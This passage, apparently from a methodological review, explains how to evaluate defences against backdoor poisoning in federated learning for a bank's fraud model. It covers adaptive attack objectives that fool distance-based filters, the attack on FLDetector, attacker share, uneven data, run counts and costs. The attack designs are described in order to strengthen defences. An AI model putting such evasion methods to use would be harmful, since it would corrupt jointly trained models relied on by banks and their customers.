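$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \frac{1}{|W_m|}\sum_{w \in W_m} M(w) - \frac{1}{|W_b|}\sum_{w \in W_b} M(w).$$

The first term trains the model on clean and backdoored images. $M$ is the defence's score, $W_m$ is the set of malicious updates, and $W_b$ is the set of honest ones. The attacker lowers the scores of the malicious updates and also raises those of the honest ones, which is possible because every score depends on the distances between all the updates.

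With four malicious participants out of 20, the backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time and accuracy was 76.2%. The server keeps only six updates per round, so four attackers with low scores can fill four of the six places.

Suppose an attacker sees every honest update before he sends his own. If the defence holds against him, the bank can stop worrying about weaker attackers. If it fails, a real participant may still be unable to repeat the attack, because he normally can't see those updates. The bank should therefore also test an attacker who estimates the honest updates from his own data. If only the better-informed attacker succeeds, the defence depends on keeping the updates secret.

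Fenaux and colleagues claim to break 13 defences, but they tested only seven of the attacks and expect the other six to work. They also propose that the server apply an outlier filter and then retrain the averaged model on a small set of clean data. The filter removes large changes, and the retraining erases small ones. With eight malicious participants out of 20, three such combinations held the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 13.7%, 26.9% and 35.5%.

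The team calls these combinations "undefeated", apparently because the rates stay below 50%, but a trigger that works one time in three could still be useful to a fraudster. The attacks also seem to have been designed against the filters alone. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination, but they describe a backdoor only by its distance from the honest updates. Two backdoors at the same distance could differ in how well they survive retraining. A stricter test would let the attacker simulate the retraining as well.

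### When "adaptive" means very little

In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) point out that papers define an adaptive attacker differently, which makes their results hard to compare. They also found no earlier work in which the attacker adapted to several measures at once, as the attacker against Multi-Metrics later did.

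*BoBa* (2024) tests its defence against a mild adaptive attack. The defence groups participants by the kinds of data they seem to hold, and the adaptive attackers pretend to hold data from every category in the hope of joining more groups. The attack success rate was 0.0004, compared with 0.00015 for the ordinary attack. The attackers misled the grouping step but didn't train their updates against the defence as a whole, and the paper acknowledges that many other strategies remain to be explored. It is hard to judge a claim that a defence passed an adaptive test without knowing what the attacker optimised.

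Tests with an adaptive attack also need an ordinary attack for comparison. Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack against FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and flags participants whose updates differ too much from the prediction. Their attacker sends the predicted update plus a harmful change whose length equals the average prediction error. FLDetector missed every attacker on FEMNIST. However, it had also missed every attacker on slightly altered FEMNIST data without the adaptive attack, so the failure reflects the detector's weakness more than the attack's design.

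### Attacker share and uneven data

Testing a defence at a single setting can miss the point at which it fails. Fenaux and colleagues tested one, two, four and eight malicious participants out of 20 and reported the smallest number that broke each defence. The bank has to include the case where one in three participants is malicious, which is outside the range of many published tests.

Uneven data can make a defence more or less effective, as in FedBAP's tests. When Fenaux and colleagues gave participants different mixtures of classes, Multi-Metrics failed against two attackers instead of four, but FLAME withstood two and failed against four.

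The clean model also needs re-testing at each level of unevenness, because uneven data can lower accuracy without any attack. Khan and colleagues did this for the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST. As they made the data more uneven, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% without an attack and from 80% to 59% under attack. A stronger attack lowered it to 51%. Most of the extra loss therefore came from the attack.

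### How many runs are enough

Abad and colleagues ran one attack ten times against each defence in a set. Accuracy on clean data was stable for most of the defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half, so a single run could have made one of those look excellent or useless.

Suppose the bank runs a test $n$ times and the defence holds every time. At 95% confidence, it can rule out only failure rates above

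$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a defence succeeds in all three test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. For ten successful runs out of ten, the upper limit is 26%. To rule out a failure rate above 5%, the bank needs 59 successful runs without a failure. It should also report the worst run, because it will deploy one trained model, not an average of ten.

### The price of the defence

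Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much a defence worsens a fraud model. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate. The bank should instead compare how many frauds the model catches and how many legitimate payments it blocks, with and without the defence.

It should also calculate these figures for each company. If a filter keeps excluding one company's updates, the joint model may get worse mainly for that company's customers, and an average over all payments could hide this.

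A comparison of defences should also include running time. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, three defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings. A bank that retrains its model every month could accept that delay when checking training data, but a check on each incoming payment has to finish while the customer is still at the till.
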